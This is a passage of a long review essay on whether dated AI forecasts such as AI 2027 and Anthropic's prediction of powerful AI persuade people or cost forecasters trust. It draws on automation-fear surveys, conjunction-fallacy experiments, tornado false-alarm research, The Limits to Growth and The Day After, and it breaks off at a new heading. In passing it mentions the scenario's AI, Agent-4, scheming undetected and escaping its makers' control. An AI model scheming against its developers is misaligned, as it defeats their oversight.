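Information about personal risk has had clearer effects on policy views. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 American workers in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They first asked workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average estimate was about 35%.

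Half the workers then saw an estimate of the risk to their own occupation next to their own guess, in red if it was higher and in green if it was lower. Workers who learned that the risk was up to 50 points higher than they had guessed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards redistribution, on an index that covered taxes, unemployment benefits and basic income. Those who learned that it was at least 50 points higher moved 0.34 standard deviations. They also favoured an average income tax rate four points higher than they otherwise would have, and thought themselves 9.3 points more likely to join or stay in a union. Learning that the risk was lower than they had guessed had no clear effect on workers' support for redistribution. Neither higher nor lower estimates made workers more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation.

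The estimates were weak evidence, since they were averages of guesses by workers in each occupation in a 2020 survey. Golin and Rauh don't defend them as forecasts. Some participants read that the number came from expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed that survey, while others read that it came from people in jobs like theirs. The expert label didn't make the number more persuasive. If anything, the workers' label had more influence on views about redistribution, though that difference could be due to chance.

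Battiston and colleagues describe a later experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) that made the threat even more personal by showing workers a video of a language model doing the task they did most often in their job. The video affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Menon and Zhang's texts said that AI would threaten many professions, leaving readers to work out what this meant for them. Golin and Rauh gave people a number about their own occupation and told them how wrong they had been. Their biggest effects also came from people who had badly underestimated the risk, and an average across the whole sample can hide such a group's response. Similarly, the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, who had more room to become worried than people who already expected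 the worst.

AI 2027 is closer to the general kind of warning, because most of its action takes place among AI developers and government officials. An office worker would recognise more of their own life in the Citrini memo, in which a product manager ends up driving for Uber.

### What people already expected

Many people were worried about AI's effect on jobs before any researcher warned them. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, two-thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Years earlier, Americans surveyed in GovAI's *Trend across time* disagreed, on average, that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. The researchers randomly specified a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, because an older version of the question had not given one.

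In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (July 2026), Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Golin and Rauh's figure of 35% over ten years would be about 8% over two if the risk were constant. The surveys had different samples and questions, and few people convert risks between periods so precisely. But the newer estimate is higher even though its question covered only generative AI, while the older question also covered robots and other automation, so fear of losing a job has probably grown a good deal.

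People who worry about jobs don't necessarily worry about the events in AI 2027. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments, including mass unemployment, AGI and a superintelligence that nobody could control. The strong consensus was on medical breakthroughs, which 82.6% expected AI to bring. Most of these people would therefore come to a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a hopeful picture of AI already in mind.

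Existing opinions may also explain why policy preferences are hard to move. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that the American public supported retraining, a job guarantee and a universal basic income, while experts favoured narrower measures such as retraining. People who already want the government to act don't need a predicted date to persuade them. Others may oppose a basic income because of its cost or because they distrust the government, and hearing that AI will arrive in 2026 does not address either objection.

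Party loyalty could also make opinions harder to change. A study of North Americans described in Dolan (2026), *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, linked beliefs about AI's economic effects to existing political divisions and warned that politicians could exploit them. Battiston and colleagues found that people on the left and right reacted similarly to their statements, and that the optimistic and balanced statements reduced polarisation. These findings are compatible. The statements came from a fictitious politician with no party, so participants couldn't reject them because of who was delivering them. Supporters and opponents of a real president might react quite differently from each other.

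### A paragraph and a long story

None of these experiments gave people a whole scenario. Menon and Zhang's participants read a short description, while people who finish AI 2027 spend far longer reading and follow a chain of events in which each step is meant to make the next more believable. If people reject an early date because they can't see how it could happen, a story might persuade them. It might also backfire, since each step gives sceptical readers something else to doubt.

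The experiments also measured the effect of only one exposure. People who encounter AI 2027 might see a video in July and a newspaper headline in January, then hear a friend joke that the apocalypse has been postponed. Repetition could produce an effect that a single text doesn't, but much of what people hear later will contradict the original warning.

Opinion does change over longer periods. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Nobody can say how much of this rise came from scenarios, because in those five years young people also started using chatbots, looked for jobs and read a lot of other news about AI.

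An experiment that varied the date in a full story and questioned readers again months later would need many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per version, more than twice as many as Menon and Zhang probably had in each group. A newer experiment, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, received ethics approval from Cornell University in June 2026 and planned for 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

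People would also have to finish the story. Researchers can pay them to, but paid readers may react differently from people who chose to read it. Analysing only those who finished would lose the benefit of random assignment, because a version with an unbelievable date might drive away sceptics and leave only readers who were easily convinced.

Even a large experiment of this kind could miss the effects that scenario writers care about most. If one person in a thousand changed career after watching the 80,000 Hours video, an audience of ten million would include 10,000 people who did so, but a group of 610 would include fewer than one on average.

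## Whether detail and exact dates make a warning credible

Detail can make a warning more convincing, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. An exact date can also change how much people trust whoever gave it, especially once the date has passed. Researchers have studied these effects with elections, icy roads and tornadoes. These are nearer and more familiar than superintelligence, so the results apply only partly to AI scenarios.

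### An invasion of Poland

The classic experiments on detail are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, the two psychologists surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. By the conjunction rule, the second estimate should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high.

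Two similar comparisons gave the same pattern. The one about floods used students, from a sample of 245 in Canada. (The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
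| 30% fall in American oil consumption | dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The effect was smaller for oil than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this was because people asked about oil consumption think of prices anyway. From similar problems, they concluded that naming a cause makes an event seem more likely when the cause explains the event, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader. The last condition holds for someone who starts AI 2027 without ever having wondered how an AI could get out of its makers' control, but not for an AI researcher who has thought about it for years.

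The forecasters weren't necessarily wrong to be influenced by the detail. Each saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and those whose version didn't mention Poland may have overlooked a real danger and guessed too low. If so, the detail helped the others imagine that danger, which is roughly what Kokotajlo thinks scenarios are for.

But people make the same mistake even when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the statement about age concerned a different man, the share making the error fell to 29%. The error seems to depend on whether the details support each other, as most details in a well-made story do.

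Added detail raises belief only so far. Even with the invasion included, the forecasters put the chance of a break at about one in 200, so the detail tripled their estimate but they still thought a break very unlikely. Details that clash can also lower belief. Participants correctly judged that a man was less likely to be both bored by music and a hobby jazz player than to be either one alone. A reader who thinks an AI company would quickly notice a scheming AI may find AI 2027 less believable each time Agent-4 schemes without being caught.

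Tversky and Kahneman also worried that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. In AI 2027, the intelligence explosion comes at the end of a chain of steps. A delay could happen in many ways, none of which makes as good a story. If readers judge the two as Tversky and Kahneman expected, they will underrate the chance of a delay even if they find each step of the scenario reasonable.

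### Asking about 100 men

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings.

Tversky and Kahneman had themselves published some of the evidence for Gigerenzer's point. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made the error, and 11% did so when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The wording therefore greatly affects how often people make the error, although "disappear" is too strong.

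This suggests that writers could easily improve scenarios by asking readers to picture 100 possible futures, then saying in how many of them each major step happens. Scott Alexander came close when he called AI 2027 an "80th percentile fast scenario", but he wrote that in a launch post rather than in the scenario itself. The experiments on frequencies used a question about heart attacks, and nobody has shown that the same wording would work on someone who has read 50 pages of a scenario written like a thriller.

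### Imagining a winner

Simply imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a study reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined the outcome of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those told to imagine Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those told to imagine Gerald Ford winning did.

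In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its wins and losses did not differ. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

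Carroll concluded that ease of imagining was enough to make an event seem more likely, without any reasoning about causes. The heart-attack experiment suggests that causes matter more than that, because moving one detail to another man halved the errors without making anything much harder to picture. A scenario could work in both ways, since it gives people an outcome to picture and reasons why it might happen.

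In the football study, imagination changed what students thought about one memorable event but not their numerical forecast of the season. Similarly, the texts in the survey experiment on job losses raised worry but barely changed when people thought the jobs would go. A viewer of the 80,000 Hours video could also become more afraid of AI without changing their mind about the year.

Carroll's students imagined an outcome on request, whereas a reader of AI 2027 may be absorbed in the plot for an hour. Absorption could strengthen the effect, because a reader who wants to know what happens next pays less attention to objections. It could also make no difference, since people get absorbed in disaster films without expecting the disaster. Researchers could test this by presenting the same predictions as a story and as a list, then asking people some weeks later how probable they think the predictions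 are.

### Precise numbers and stated odds

Forecasters have to trade precision against the chance of being right. Tversky and Kahneman compared a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% with one that it will be between 3% and 12%. The wider forecast is more likely to be correct, but the narrower one may be more useful. They thought a good forecast lies between a single number, which is sure to be wrong, and a range so wide that it tells people very little. A forecast of AGI "in 2027" is close to the single number, while "this century" is close to the overly wide range.

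A precise range can also seem a better description than a broad one because it is near the typical value, even when people think it covers fewer cases. In another of their experiments, 68% of 105 Stanford students said that weighing 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of a woman at Stanford than weighing over 135 pounds. But 78% of a second group said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds.

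If the same is true of years, exactness would make a date more convincing only when the date is close to what people already expect. That would fit the survey experiment in which 2060 worried people at least as much as 2026 did. But this is a guess, because the students were describing someone's weight, not deciding whether to trust anyone.

There is better evidence on whether admitting uncertainty weakens a warning. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) described a laboratory experiment by the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn, in which participants repeatedly used a forecast and a recommendation to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They followed the recommendation more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

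This is encouraging for scenario writers who fear that a percentage will make their story less dramatic. But LeClerc and Joslyn's participants faced the same decision repeatedly, so they could learn what a given percentage meant in practice. Readers can't learn to judge a 30% forecast for 2027 this way, because the year will happen only once.

### Tornado warnings

Most research on missed predictions is about weather warnings. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) reported in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of tornado warnings over the previous five years were false alarms. Americans in tornado-prone areas still take shelter, so missed predictions do not always destroy trust.

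Three of the main studies reached different answers:

| Study | Evidence | Effect of more false alarms in an area |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | tornado deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | more people die or get hurt |
| Trainor and colleagues | what people did after recent warnings | fewer people protect themselves |
| Lim and colleagues | surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast | no detectable effect |

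*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), compared areas with different false alarm ratios. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The effects are large, but deaths only indirectly measure whether people obeyed the warnings.

Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by interviewing people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take any protective action. Their odds of doing so were about 18% lower for each ten-point increase in the ratio, assuming the researchers entered it in percentage points, as the size of the coefficient suggests. The researchers urged significant caution about this result.

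The researchers' other findings make this result harder to explain. Nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas over 50% of warnings were false alarms. The actual share of false alarms did not predict how frequent people thought they were, and this perceived frequency did not predict what people did. People may respond to experience without being able to report it. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

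In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) also found that people overestimated how accurate warnings were. But neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice more of them.

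Unless their skill improves, forecasters can cut false alarms only by missing more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons saw merit in this, but his earlier paper with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties by about the same amount, so accepting more of one to reduce the other would not have saved lives overall.

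### Frequency, excuses and personal cost

How often people experience false alarms is probably part of the explanation. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting early action over time. LeClerc and Joslyn could also control how many false alarms each participant experienced, while a county's average may not reflect what any one resident remembers. This difference could help explain why PreventionWeb described a clear cry-wolf effect in their laboratory when the surveys disagree.

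It may also matter whether people think the warner had a good reason. Over 80% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents described a false alarm, more or less correctly, as a predicted event that didn't happen. More than three-quarters of these people commented on blame unprompted. Some thought false alarms were unjustified, and others that the forecasters had been right to warn them even though no tornado came. This difference in opinion didn't significantly predict whether people took shelter. A forecaster who explains a miss well may keep more goodwill, but the tornado research doesn't show that people will act on the next warning.

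The third difference is how much a false alarm burdens the people who believe it. Sheltering from a tornado may take minutes, whereas residents who didn't want to evacuate cited travel expenses, dangerous roads, inconvenience and looting, according to Insurance Journal. Yet earlier research that Trainor and colleagues reviewed found little or no false-alarm effect for hurricanes, even though evacuation can be very expensive. One possible reason is that people can see that a hurricane is real even when it misses their town, because they can watch it hit another.

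False alarms can also take an emotional toll. After a warning siren in Carnation repeatedly went off by mistake, a resident told the magazine Nautilus that she would still panic if she heard it, but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She also leaves town every Wednesday, when the siren is tested.

### A single date

Tornado warnings are a weak comparison for predictions about AGI. Residents hear many tornado warnings from one official source and can see within hours whether a tornado came. AI 2027 is one warning, from a small private group, about something that has never happened. Most people also can't respond to it with a simple precaution like going down to the basement. The weather studies show that trust can survive many misses, but those misses came from an institution that people had also seen get it right.

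For a single date, the damage should depend heavily on how certain people thought the forecaster was. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that a forecaster knows the field well or is an alarmist. Suppose that if the forecaster is an alarmist, the event has only a 2% chance of happening by the stated date. If it doesn't happen, the reader should lower their trust as follows (the starting figures are invented):

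| Chance the reader thinks the forecaster gave | Belief that the forecaster knows the field, before the date | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |

In the first row, a competent forecaster would have expected a miss 70% of the time, so a miss lowers the reader's trust from 50% to 42% (0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98)). A reader who remembers the 30% forecast loses a little trust, while one who remembers a confident prediction of doom loses nearly all of it, although the forecaster told both the same thing. Real people don't do this arithmetic, and nobody has measured how much one missed AI date reduces trust. But the example shows why a forecaster's credibility can suffer more from readers forgetting the caveats than from the miss itself.

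### Checking Anthropic's prediction

The strongest practical argument for dates is that other people can check them. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", which it described as a system that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Late that year, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. As far as the author knew, no other AI company had an official one. The paper put the chance of the prediction coming true at only about 6%.

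The post also shows how much work a date leaves undone. Anthropic hadn't said exactly what powerful AI would be able to do, so Redwood Research proposed three tests:

- It can do all or nearly all AI research and development without human help.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it can do nearly all the remote research work of any given company.
- It can do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

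If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is wrong. Anthropic hadn't given a probability either. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Anthropic used words like "could" in some of its other statements. Redwood Research assumed about 50% for the sake of argument. It noted that such a forecast has a good chance of failing even if the forecaster is well calibrated, so people shouldn't conclude too much from one miss. But it thought it very important that Anthropic admit a miss and change its views.

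Waiting until July 2027 would do little to help anyone who needed to prepare, so the post worked backwards from that date to set earlier milestones. To meet the date, AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and around 5 times by September, and take over their work entirely by December. Redwood Research itself expected perhaps a twofold speed-up by early 2027.

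In August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was doubling the speed of programmers at the leading companies. If he was right, progress was well behind the path that Anthropic's date required, but about half a year ahead of what Redwood Research had expected. (METR's later estimate for Anthropic covers the pace of AI progress as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.) This comparison told people more than a statement that powerful AI might arrive soon could have, and it was available almost a year before the final test.

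The specific date exposed a disagreement that would otherwise have been easy to miss. Both organisations take powerful AI seriously, and Redwood Research thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. But one of them considers early 2027 a realistic expectation, while the other considers it very unlikely.

### Preparing for the wrong year

The argument that dates prompt people to prepare has less support. Carroll's experiments suggest that picturing an event makes it seem more likely, but his students didn't have to do anything about it. The survey experiment that varied the date of job losses found no effect on policy preferences. People can also reject a near date and still want urgent preparation. Redwood Research, for example, thinks society is badly unprepared for AI that probably won't arrive by early 2027.

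A date can even make preparation worse. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from June 2025, quoted an argument about funders who all correctly believe that AGI will probably come within ten years. Each supports the projects that would help most in that time, so projects that would take 30 years to help get nothing, and the funders are unprepared if AGI takes longer.

This problem is easier to fix than disbelief. Funders can agree to spend a fixed share of their money on slow projects. A forecast that gives probabilities for a range of dates would help them choose that share, unlike a title that names a single year.

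### The dates people hear

The same discussion contained some direct evidence that short forecasts keep people from hearing about longer ones. One commenter said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The post's author, who had been in the community of people worried about AI since 2011, replied, "I honestly didn't know that." Almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. If he had missed the longer forecasts, people who had only watched a video about AI 2027 had little chance of hearing them.

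The first commenter accepted that coverage was biased towards very short timelines, and thought there was a reasonable case for this because those futures require action now. But he expected many people to conclude that experts had confidently predicted them, and he expected this to cause conflict later. Another commenter replied that short dates spread because they are exciting, so even if they deserve extra attention, they are unlikely to get the right amount.

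One exchange on a forum can't show how common this is. Newspapers' coverage of the revised forecast in January 2026 is stronger evidence that caveats get lost, but it doesn't show what readers remembered. A survey could settle this fairly cheaply by asking people who had heard of AI 2027 what it predicted and how confidently. If most of them answered "the end of the world" and "very", the bottom row of the trust table would apply.

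### Exhaustion

A missed date may also wear out the people who believed it. *Consider chilling out in 2028* argued that the AI safety community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which makes sense in a burning house but not in one that takes decades to sink into quicksand. Nobody can stay alarmed for that long, and people without a workable escape plan end up exhausted and in the same danger.

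He therefore proposed that if the world in January 2028 felt basically as it had in mid-2025, people should pause and ask whether the focus on doom was helping. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level.

Most of the objections concerned the year. Few forecasters expected anything terrible before 2028, so its absence would be weak evidence for or against their views. One commenter, who expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if transformative AI hadn't arrived, suggested 2032 or 2034 instead. Another thought the advice was backwards, because people who expect AGI in the 2030s should rest now and work hardest near the end.

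Others questioned whether dates had much to do with burnout. One said he would work about as hard if his timelines became five years shorter or 15 years longer. Another thought people burn out when their efforts stop producing results they can feel. If so, a well-run campaign could survive a missed date, while members of a failing one could burn out before the date arrived.

The post's author also suggested that some people's sense of doom came from early childhood trauma, which they projected onto AI. He said he wasn't sure of this, and a commenter saw no reason to prefer it over other explanations if the predictions did turn out to be distorted. The argument about exhaustion doesn't depend on this claim, but it rests on people's accounts of themselves and their friends. Nobody has tracked AI safety workers past a predicted date that proved wrong to see how many give up. The Carnation resident's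 case is a poor substitute for that data, because a real siren near her home wore her down.

It isn't clear that dropping dates would help, because a warning with no date gives people who fear the catastrophe no natural point at which to relax. The author could propose a review in 2028 only because AI 2027 described a "plausible timeline" in enough detail to compare with events.

He also saw that believers could explain away a quiet 2027 by calling AI 2027 a self-defeating prediction, one that had gone viral and changed what happened. People would then have a reason to carry on as before. He asked others to work out in advance what they would expect to see if the prediction had prevented itself and what they would expect if it had been wrong. If it had prevented itself, there should be evidence, such as a law that limited training or a company that chose not to build a system it could have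 built. If the leading companies try as hard as they can and still have no superhuman coder, publicity was not why the forecast failed, and it was too early.

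## Nuclear winter, The Day After and The Limits to Growth

Even if 2027 passes uneventfully, it will take years to see how AI 2027 helped or hurt its authors. Some older warnings are easier to judge. *The Limits to Growth* was a 1972 book about resources and pollution, and *The Day After* was a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Three weeks before the film aired, scientists announced the theory of nuclear winter. All three described catastrophes that haven't happened, and all three reached people in power. Only the book became notorious for getting dates wrong, although it didn't quite make the predictions people remember.

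### How World3 works

The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people worried about long-term global problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it. But according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, the main architect of the method was the engineer Jay Forrester, who had built the forerunner of World3, the team's computer model.

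World3 simulates the years from 1900 to 2100. Its parts affect each other in loops:

- Factories make goods, including more factories, so industry tends to grow exponentially.
- A richer world has more food and health care, so fewer people die and the population grows.
- Industry uses up a fixed stock of non-renewable resources. As the stock shrinks, extracting the rest takes more machinery, which leaves less money for replacing worn-out factories.
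- Factories and farms pollute, and after a delay the pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

The delays are much of the reason the simulated world overshoots its limits and then shrinks. By the time the damage appears, there are already more people and factories than the planet can support.

In the "standard run", which continues the trends of the time, resources become scarce first. Industry declines in the early twenty-first century, farms lose the fertiliser and machinery they depend on, and eventually the population falls. With twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse. Growth still ends before 2100 in runs that add cleaner factories, better harvests and effective birth control. The simulated world becomes stable only if people also deliberately stop the growth of industry and population. If they wait until 2000 instead of starting in 1975,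 it is too late.

*The Limits to Growth* said that its graphs showed tendencies and were not exact predictions for any particular year. But it put a loose date on its main conclusion, that the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years if trends continued unchanged.

### Out of oil by 1992

The book's most famous dates came from a table of resources and not from World3. For each resource, the table gave the number of years that known reserves would last at current rates of use. It then gave the number if use kept growing. A stock that lasts *s* years at a constant rate lasts only ln(1 + *rs*) ÷ *r* years if use grows by a fraction *r* each year. Known reserves of oil would have lasted 31 years at a constant rate, and use was growing by 3.9% a year, so the calculation is

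ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) ÷ 0.039 ≈ 20 years.

A last column repeated this with five times the known reserves:

| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 |

Readers can turn the third column into dates by adding its figures to 1972, as the journalist Ronald Bailey did in *Forbes* in 1989. He wrote that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992.

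The Limits to Growth hadn't predicted that. It predicted that most of the important resources would be extremely expensive a century later. Known reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can extract at a profit, and they grow as companies look for more. The book allowed for this with the last column, and its World3 model assumed enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use, though they would last only about 60 years if use grew by 4% a year.

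Still, The Limits to Growth made the mistake easy. Readers who see a table of years left are likely to work out when each resource would run out, and few will remember that the numbers were meant to show the effect of exponential growth.

Early readers also made The Limits to Growth sound more urgent than it was. A 1972 New York Times review summarised it as "Either civilization or growth must end, and soon", although the book's timeframe was a hundred years. The reviewers thought the computer made arbitrary assumptions sound scientific, and critics later accused AI 2027 of similar false rigor.

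### Nordhaus and the Sussex group

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, published one of the harshest critiques in 1973. It targeted Forrester's earlier model, which shared many features with World3. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes his complaint that Forrester showed "some lack of humility toward predicting the future". Forrester had run his model 130 years ahead, and its output showed the world's material standard of living peaking in 1990. That was wrong, because average incomes kept rising.

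Nordhaus's deeper objections were that Forrester had not checked his equations against data and had left out how economies adapt. When copper gets scarce, its price rises, so people look for more copper, use less of it, or switch to something else. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the model by testing its link between income and births as if nothing else affected births, when the model combined that link with several others. This is a reasonable defence of how the model handles births, but it doesn't address the model's lack of prices. MacroBusiness argues that Nordhaus's own climate economics later relied on poor data too, which may be true but doesn't make Forrester's model any better.

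*Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex, was longer than the book it criticised, and American Scientist calls it the most carefully argued rebuttal. The group found that the collapse in World3 depended heavily on how the model treated technology. Population and industry grew exponentially, whereas improvements usually came as single jumps, such as a one-time doubling of resources. When the group let resource supplies and pollution control improve by one or two per cent every year, the model no longer collapsed.

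That refutes the book only if such improvements can continue. At 2% a year, they add up to a sevenfold gain over a century. Meadows and her colleagues replied, in a response printed with the American edition, that new technology costs money, takes time to spread and can't overcome physical limits for ever. They thought the Sussex group had assumed away the limits it was supposed to be testing. The Sussex group could make a similar objection to the book's model, since a model with fixed resources and occasional improvements will nearly always end in collapse. Running the models couldn't settle the dispute, because each side had built its answer into its assumptions.

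This was a serious weakness in a model meant to guide governments. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated how suitable the model was for making policy.

### Fifty years of data

World3 has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, found in 2008 that three decades of data fitted the standard run fairly well. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios with newer figures and found that the one with the smallest declines, in which people stop growth deliberately, fitted worst.

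But Herrington also found that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. All of them begin with growth, as the real world did, so a good fit up to 2020 is weak evidence of whether a collapse comes next. In her two best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within about a decade, but the world then collapses in one and declines only moderately in the other, so the 2030s should be a much better test.

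### What the book changed

*The Limits to Growth* reached some policymakers before it was published. Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, saw an early version and wrote to the Commission's president in February 1972, urging Europe to rethink its pursuit of economic growth. Mansholt became president himself the following month. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of similar questions, which appeared in 1980 as *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. *The Limits to Growth* has sold 10 million copies.

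No major government adopted the central proposal of *The Limits to Growth*, a planned end to growth, but the book influenced what people argued about. Nordhaus (1992) acknowledged in *Lethal Model 2* that it had convinced many people that the world was entering an "era of limits". The 1973 oil crisis probably helped, although an Arab embargo caused that shortage, not empty wells. In a hostile essay, *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo traces the book's ideas into current research on "planetary boundaries", which tries to define safe limits for human pressure on the environment. In this account, the book survived because people stopped judging it as a forecast and began to value it as a moral story.

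That may be part of the reason, but the comparisons with data suggest that some readers still value it as a forecast. The false dates gave opponents an easy answer for decades, and anyone who raised the subject first had to explain why there was still oil. American Scientist observes that policymakers take climate models much more seriously than World3. But climate models rest largely on well-tested physics, so World3 might have struggled for respect even without the 1992 date.

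### 100 million viewers

*The Day After* did not predict a date for nuclear war. It follows a doctor, a farming family, an airman and others around Kansas City and the nearby university town of Lawrence while news bulletins report a growing crisis in Germany. Both sides then launch missiles, and the film leaves it unclear which fired first. Many of the characters die at once, and others die later from radiation sickness or violence.

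ABC showed *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million Americans, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). It drew 46% of homes with a television and 62% of those with one switched on. Weeks of argument beforehand accounted for some of this audience. Groups that wanted the superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals organised viewing parties, and one campaigner boasted that the network was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives warned of public hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

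On the whole, Americans neither panicked nor rose up. Helplines received few calls. The White House received so many that operators needed a day to count them, but ABC got only about 1,000, most of them supportive.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found no real change in people's views of nuclear war or defence. Unexpectedly, the film seemed to help President Ronald Reagan, because people rallied to their leader.

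Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, got different results by asking about feelings and intentions. They interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second interview, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. But they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

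These findings are compatible, since a film can frighten people without changing their minds about missiles. The survey experiments on AI similarly found that people worried more but supported much the same policies. Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour. About as many didn't trust the Soviet Union to keep to a freeze, and the film gave them no new reason to trust it.

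Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched the film. They attributed this to the publicity, which is plausible, but it makes the film's own effect harder to isolate. In the same weeks, the United States was deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in response. Either event could have made people gloomier.

Viewers who already had firm opinions tended to keep them. One television programme followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. The family that favoured a freeze thought the film would wake people up, while the other dismissed it as propaganda. The freeze groups had wanted to reach people without strong views, but the evidence of the film's effect on them is mostly anecdotal. Six months later, a final-year high school student told the New York Times that nuclear weapons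 would be a major factor in their first vote that autumn, and thought the film had something to do with it. Another student called the film a flop.

### A viewer at Camp David

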